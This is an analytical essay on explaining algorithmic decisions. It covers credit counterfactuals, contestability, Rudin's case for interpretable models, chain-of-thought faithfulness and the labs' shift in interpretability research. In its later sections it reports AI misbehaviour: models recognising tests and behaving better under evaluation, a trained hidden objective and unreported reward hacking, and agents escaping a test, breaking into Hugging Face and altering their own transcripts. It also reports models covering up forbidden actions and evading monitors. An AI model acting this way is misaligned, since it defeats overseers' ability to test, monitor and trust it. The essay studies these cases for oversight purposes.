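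The purpose is less decisive when features interact. Suppose a model adds up an applicant's risk in points of log-odds. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points, but neither adds any alone. Overdue payments add 3 points by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share under the bank's method | Points saved by correcting this factor alone |
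|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name overdue payments and inquiries. If the applicant were 3.5 points over the limit, she would have to correct both to be approved, although correcting either of the other two factors alone would be enough. And if the lender had recorded her use of credit wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check that entry.

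Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always solve the problem. A model might apply a penalty if either of two entries is bad. When both are bad, correcting one achieves nothing, so this ranking would leave out both. The public-housing family was in much the same position. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the aim of helping applicants is a reason against using the bank's method here, but isn't enough to determine what should replace it. A lender could do better by also testing corrections in pairs, though the number of tests grows quickly with the number of factors.

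### Understanding, changing and contesting a decision

A bank that tells an applicant which entry counted most against her may help her understand the refusal without helping her contest it or change the next decision.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that an applicant needs different information to contest a decision than to change it. An applicant seeking recourse wants a different decision in future and takes for granted that the model was right to refuse her, whereas one contesting the refusal suspects that it was wrong. They define making a decision contestable as giving her information she can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. Evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough, even without proof, because it should trigger a review.

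Advice about recourse has to concern things an applicant can change, such as her savings, while complaints of discrimination usually concern things she can't, such as her race or age. Huang and Grote infer that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes.

Even a search for discrimination may require many counterfactuals. A rejected job applicant might have got an interview if she had been a white man, but not if she had been a white woman or a man of her own race. To rule out discrimination on five such characteristics, a company would have to test 31 combinations, even with only one alternative for each characteristic.

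The applicant must also understand what a counterfactual implies for their own case. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun, but would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The pattern is sensible in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the prediction is probably wrong for him. He could use the counterfactual to argue this if he knew enough about diet and his illness to see the connection.

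### Errors in the data or the calculation

Counterfactuals are least helpful when the model is working as intended but something else has gone wrong. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The bank may have recorded a figure wrongly, used old data or calculated the ratio with the wrong formula. If it tells her what ratio would have passed, and her real ratio already meets that limit, she will see that there has been a mistake. But it could also truthfully tell her that she would have passed with a larger deposit, and she would then spend years saving for one because of the bank's mistake.

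Huang and Grote recommend showing people the record and asking them to confirm it, which is cheaper and much more reliable. The GDPR already gives people a right to see their data. But checking the record can miss a mistake in a figure that the bank calculates, so Huang and Grote go too far in claiming that it guarantees finding any input error. Suppose Aisha earns £40,000 and owes £12,000, a debt-to-income ratio of 30%, but the bank divides her debts by her take-home pay of £30,000 and gets 40%. Every entry on her form is correct, so she can find the mistake only if the bank also shows her the ratio.

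They also want to let applicants query the model themselves. A person could enter her own changes, such as a different address, a different age, or both, and see what the model would have decided, instead of receiving one counterfactual the bank picked. They would cap the number of queries because repeated queries can let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

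This would also help with data errors, if applicants used it well. Aisha would do best to start by testing her own application with the figures she knows to be right. If the model approves it, the bank's record must be wrong. But if she enters her debts and income and the bank's software applies the same faulty formula to them, the refusal will stand and seem justified.

Few people would think of this unaided, so Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier complaints. A case worker might advise Yaojun to ask about his diet, as a doctor might ask about habits a patient hadn't connected with his headaches. Huang and Grote concede that this would be expensive, that it could conflict with trade secrecy, and that better-off applicants might use what they learn to game the system. They have not tried the proposal, and they leave open how much cost a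 right to an explanation can justify.

### The provider's choice

The company that made the decision usually also chooses the explanation. This matters little when both the company and the applicant want her to qualify next time. But when she suspects discrimination, the company may face bad publicity or a lawsuit if she finds evidence of it, so it has an interest in giving her an explanation that won't hurt the company.

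A provider can mislead a rejected applicant without lying. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience and would also have got it if he were white. If the extra year counts as the smaller change, a standard search will report it and leave race out, and Kenji would go away and gain experience. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for a provider's choice of the explanation that suits its own interests.

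A company can also use advice about recourse to steer people toward choices that benefit the company. For example, a bank might tell refused applicants to open a savings account with it when paying off a debt elsewhere would have worked equally well.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require companies to give the explanation that best shows why the decision was made. Huang and Grote answer that this helps people understand a decision but not contest it. Kenji's race may not have been the main reason for his rejection, but if he would have been hired as a white man with the same record, he has grounds to complain. Huang and Grote would let him rely on any counterfactual that changes a characteristic the employer may not use. It would have to be robust enough to justify a review, but it would not have to describe the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.

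The US ban on leaving out a principal reason offers some protection, but lenders still choose the method for identifying principal reasons. A regulator could require each lender to commit to one method before the lender sees any applications, to stop it switching methods to hide an awkward reason. Letting applicants ask their own questions would further reduce the lender's control over the explanation, but applicants would still have to trust that the answers came from the model that refused them. A court or data protection authority could check this by running the refused application through the model.

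## When is access to the model's internal workings needed?

A data protection authority that reruns a refused application needs a copy of the bank's model, but it doesn't need to know what happens between input and output. Most of the checks described so far also only require changing an input and recording the new result. Páez doubts that relating inputs to outputs is enough for understanding a system. In practice, it may also not be enough for finding a misleading cue that the model has learned, judging whether the model will work on new kinds of data, or auditing the company that provides it.

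### A cue that accuracy tests reward

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced a rule that anyone could read: pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die.

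The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below average. A hospital that followed the model and sent these patients home would have denied them that treatment.

Accuracy tests couldn't expose the problem because the test patients had received the same care, so treating asthma as a sign of lower risk made the predictions more accurate. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they decided against using the neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. This worry proved justified when Caruana, Lou and colleagues later fitted an additive model and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, like asthma, seemed to protect patients.

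A readable model trained on the same data revealed the cue, so nobody had to read the neural network's parameters. Even the readable model wasn't strictly necessary. Each record had only 46 entries, so a developer could have changed them one at a time, rerun the network and shown a doctor the results. This method works less well for a photograph or a page of text, where the cue could be any pattern of pixels or turn of phrase, and the developer wouldn't know which changes to try. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that one advantage of methods that examine a model's internals is that they can uncover hypotheses nobody would have thought of.

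### Data the model has not met

Testing a model on data from a new source can reveal more than looking inside it. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from two US hospital systems. The network ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time on new images from those systems, but 82% of the time on images from a third.

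Pneumonia was far more common in X-rays from one of the original hospital systems than in those from the other. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers showed that a network could tell the two systems apart almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside patients. The fall in performance at the third hospital showed that something was wrong, and the researchers used heat maps to help find the cause.

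A hospital can run such a trial if it has suitable patients and time to wait. Developers of general-purpose language models have a harder problem, since people use these models for almost anything. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, so it relies on tests in more limited settings. A test can also differ from real use simply because it is a test. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about what a test is measuring obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use.

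According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, called a steering vector, from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

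More tests of the same kind could not have produced that figure, because the model would have recognised those too. More realistic tests might have produced it, but convincing ones are hard to build. The figure does not measure how Sonnet 4.5 behaves with ordinary users. Subtracting the vector only partly removed the problem, and DeepMind warns that changing a model's activations can have side effects that researchers mistake for its real behaviour.

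### Auditing a provider

An auditor checking a bank for discrimination can usually work without access to the model's internals, provided the bank lets her run thousands of applications through the model and proves that it is the one in use. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) similarly assigns internal activations to developers, and logs, counterfactuals and reproducible justifications to regulators and auditors.

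An auditor who suspects that a model is concealing something may need access to its internal workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then asked four teams who knew nothing of this to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

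Only one team lost, so the result is suggestive at best. It also doesn't separate the value of the parameters from that of the training data, as some later evidence does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave automated auditors a tool that translates activations into text. These auditors investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than other auditors did, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

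Real investigators often have less to work with. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but could not send a prompt to the main model involved. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

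Henry also searched METR's and OpenAI's reports for terms such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none. Henry infers that nobody examined the model's internals, which is plausible, but a statement from either organisation would be stronger evidence. It's also unclear how much examining them would have revealed, since Henry accepts that the tools for studying such an episode are immature.

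Some outside auditors now have more access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a 2026 commentary, describes agreements OpenAI signed in November of that year with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what they are assessing, these organisations can see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and they can question staff. Goodfire will analyse the model's internals. Apollo will examine, among other things, OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage its models to work covertly against their developers, which nobody could establish from a model's answers alone.

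OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. The commentary welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

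Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations could avoid many of these investigations by choosing an interpretable model at the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a simpler post hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always matched the original model would be equivalent to it and make it unnecessary. Readers usually can't tell which explanations are wrong, so if one in ten is, an applicant has reason to doubt hers.

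This argument is strong for the bank's surrogate tree, which agrees with the bank's model on 96 of every 100 applicants. If the model is right on 85 of those 100, the tree must be right on at least 81 and at most 89, because the two differ on only four. The bank could replace the opaque model with the tree. It would lose at most four correct decisions per 100 applicants, and every explanation would describe the actual basis for the decision.

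Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might depend on age and criminal history in a way that the journalists' model didn't capture. Nobody outside the company could settle the matter by reading the formula, because it was secret.

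She also describes a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and the number of previous offences, and that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. This counts against COMPAS, but it is weak evidence that simple rules would match complex models on other tasks. Reoffending is hard to predict, and both methods are right only about two-thirds of the time, so there may have been nothing further for a more complex model to learn.

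One of Rudin's suggestions is that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. She doesn't propose banning opaque models everywhere. Under this rule, a hospital could keep an opaque model that is more accurate, but it would first have to make a serious attempt to build an interpretable one.

Her critics reply that a simple model may still be unintelligible to the people who use it. Nyrup and Robinson's doctors could calculate their model's score on paper without knowing how to combine it with a blood test. An experiment suggests that visible workings can even hinder users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who were shown a two-feature model and its weights were best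 at predicting its output. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes about unusual apartments, perhaps because they had too much information to attend to.

Another reply is that an applicant doesn't need an explanation that holds for every application. Rudin's argument works against a surrogate offered as a stand-in for the whole model, but not against a counterfactual that the bank has checked against its model. However, the theorem by Günther and colleagues partly supports Rudin, since even a true counterfactual may reveal almost nothing about other applications.

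Leonelli adds that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is a good reason not to use such explanations to settle a complaint, though it applies less to a counterfactual that has been checked against the model.

### The cost in accuracy

For data in tables, such as loan applications, using an interpretable model now seems to lose little accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used alternatives on 20 datasets. After a wide search for the best settings for each, it found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Caruana, Lou and colleagues' additive model of pneumonia risk was slightly more accurate than a random forest.

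These averages don't guarantee that a particular bank would lose nothing by using an additive model. Additive models may miss combinations of features that matter in its data, and even a small difference in performance can be expensive across a million loans. But the bank can measure the difference by training both kinds of model and testing them on borrowers left out of the training data. Given these results, a lender that says it needs an opaque model should have made that comparison.

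Images and language are harder, because a pixel or a single word means little in isolation. Google DeepMind reports some progress on models that are interpretable by design but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable systems. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which most connection weights were zero. Their mechanisms were much easier to trace, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability.

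Leonelli concludes that language models have made Rudin's advice outdated in many fields, since nobody can replace one with a decision tree. His alternative keeps the language model but doesn't use it to make the decision. Suppose someone writes to a public office to claim a benefit. The language model would read the letter and propose values for employment status, income, residency and past contributions. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables whose links carry probabilities, would then calculate whether the person qualifies. Experts would have drawn the diagram beforehand, so the claimant could dispute a particular link.

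The proposal is still a design, and Leonelli identifies converting the letter into variables as its least certain part. If the language model misreads an income, the network may calculate correctly from the wrong figure. The network could flag inconsistent values, but a wrong income can be consistent with all the others. The claimant would at least have a figure to correct.

### Models that explain themselves in words

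A language model can also explain its own answer, and many now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering. The model generates this text in the same way as any other text, so it may not reflect the model's internal workings. Researchers can test it by secretly changing something that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models several worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for that answer. Of 426 explanations for answers that matched this or a similar bias, one mentioned the bias.

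Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they asked multiple-choice questions with and without an inserted hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others suggested that the model had gained improper access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

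Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. The researchers also trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw earned a high score. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

These tests show that something influenced the answer without appearing in the text, but not how the model produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its outputs. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute whose components are easier to label, traced which components contributed to an output, and checked the result by suppressing or boosting the corresponding activity in the original model.

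One of their prompts asked for 36 + 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave reasons that would sound plausible to anyone.

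The explanation would still help a child learn addition, because the schoolbook method is correct, but it would mislead a developer who wants to predict which sums the model will get wrong. Tracing gave the researchers a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of the computation.

Stated reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can pick up a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation or a complicated plan. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made harmful tasks difficult enough to require written reasoning. The models then had trouble hiding what they were doing unless the researchers gave them substantial help.

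That protection seems to be weakening. Lindsey (2026), who led the 2025 tracing study, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

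Researchers have therefore begun to compare what a model writes with what its activations contain. The translation tool built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool's descriptions contained signs that the model had registered it was being tested, including in cases where the model hadn't written this itself.

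The descriptions are themselves post hoc explanations, and the training doesn't directly reward them for being faithful. A description could contain a false detail that doesn't hurt the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods, and anyone else who uses the tool would have to do the same.

Self-explanations are still useful for purposes that don't require them to be complete. If a model gives a proof or cites a regulation, a reader can check it without knowing whether the model used it to reach the answer. Written reasoning can also alert a monitor to trouble, as long as some of the incriminating reasoning appears in the text. According to Henry, OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July break-in. But an applicant who wants proof that her religion played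 no part in a refusal needs an explanation that includes everything relevant, and the paired loan applications of Arcuschin and colleagues show that she can't assume she has one.

### The laboratories lower their aim

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how the parts inside a network produce its behaviour. They once aimed for the kind of complete account that pragmatists consider unnecessary, but two of the field's leading teams have since prioritised more modest goals.

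Google DeepMind announced its change in December 2025. The team had been disappointed by its own and others' progress on complete reverse-engineering. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long chains of thought and agents in complex environments. Meanwhile, more capable models had made it possible to study new problems, such as deception and awareness of being tested.

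Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to one recognisable concept. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, the features turned out to be vaguer than they first appeared. One that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any faintly religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams mapping the same model also got different results.

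The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on the method and judged its progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the activations. It now thinks this was a mistake. The reconstruction improved but was never perfect, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let them do. The team learned more from trying to use the features. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false. The features were still good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

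DeepMind now recommends choosing a practical goal and a "proxy task", a test on current models that measures progress towards that goal. It advises trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and developing complicated ones only if those fail. Its favourite example is the test of Sonnet 4.5, in which the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better there than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

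The DeepMind team admits that more ambitious work might succeed and doesn't want everyone to abandon it, but wants to judge that work, too, by what people can do with it. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic objects that this way of choosing projects would have discouraged Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used. Another reader replies that most progress comes from small improvements. The disagreement is partly about time, since DeepMind wants its research to be useful within about ten years.

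Anthropic's team followed a year later with a shorter horizon, concentrating on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may reveal less in future. Another is that Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Lindsey also says that a complete account has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

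Some researchers dispute that the older aim was out of reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. After ordinary improvements in design, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model were easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activations were counted separately.

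*I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, calls the work solid but overstated in some ways, and notes that the 90% isn't directly comparable to the much lower figures people had quoted before. Knowing what most neurons respond to is also far from knowing how millions of them together produced one answer. If Cammarata is right, though, part of the case for partial methods rests on a difficulty that researchers may overcome.

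### Tests that a method can fail

Researchers who no longer have to explain the whole model can claim success more easily, and if "useful" has no precise meaning, almost any result will count. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the laboratories' pragmatism with Nyrup and Robinson's earlier proposal to judge explanations by their purpose. They accept that practical tests are valuable, but want researchers to say exactly which conclusions a successful test supports.

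For example, if a language model refuses harmful requests, evidence about its activations can answer three questions, but people tend to conclude more from each answer than it supports.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Researchers can predict refusals from them | These activations cause refusals |
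| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is *the* mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new kinds of attack |
| On one prompt where the model gave in, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on that prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

Mistakes of this kind are common. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which a detector accurately identified a concept from a model's activations, but pushing the activations in the same direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. In another case they cite, disabling a group of components suppressed a behaviour on the test questions, but the result didn't generalise to other questions. Automatic scores for how well a description fits a feature can be high even when the underlying structure is random.

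DeepMind's team recognises part of the danger in its guidance. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and miss every strategic deception. The team tells researchers to keep looking for ways a method could pass a test without achieving the real goal, and to ask beforehand whether a pass would change their minds. Where the goal is understanding, the team suggests making a prediction that could turn out false, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively.

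Joshi and colleagues would add that a correct prediction on one set of prompts isn't enough reason to expect a correct one on a different set. The experiment with the hidden objective is a stricter test than most, because the auditors didn't know the objective and one team failed to find it. A bank could test its own explanations in a similar way. It would hide known faults in a copy of its model, decide how many of them staff must find, and then give the explanations to staff who don't know the faults.
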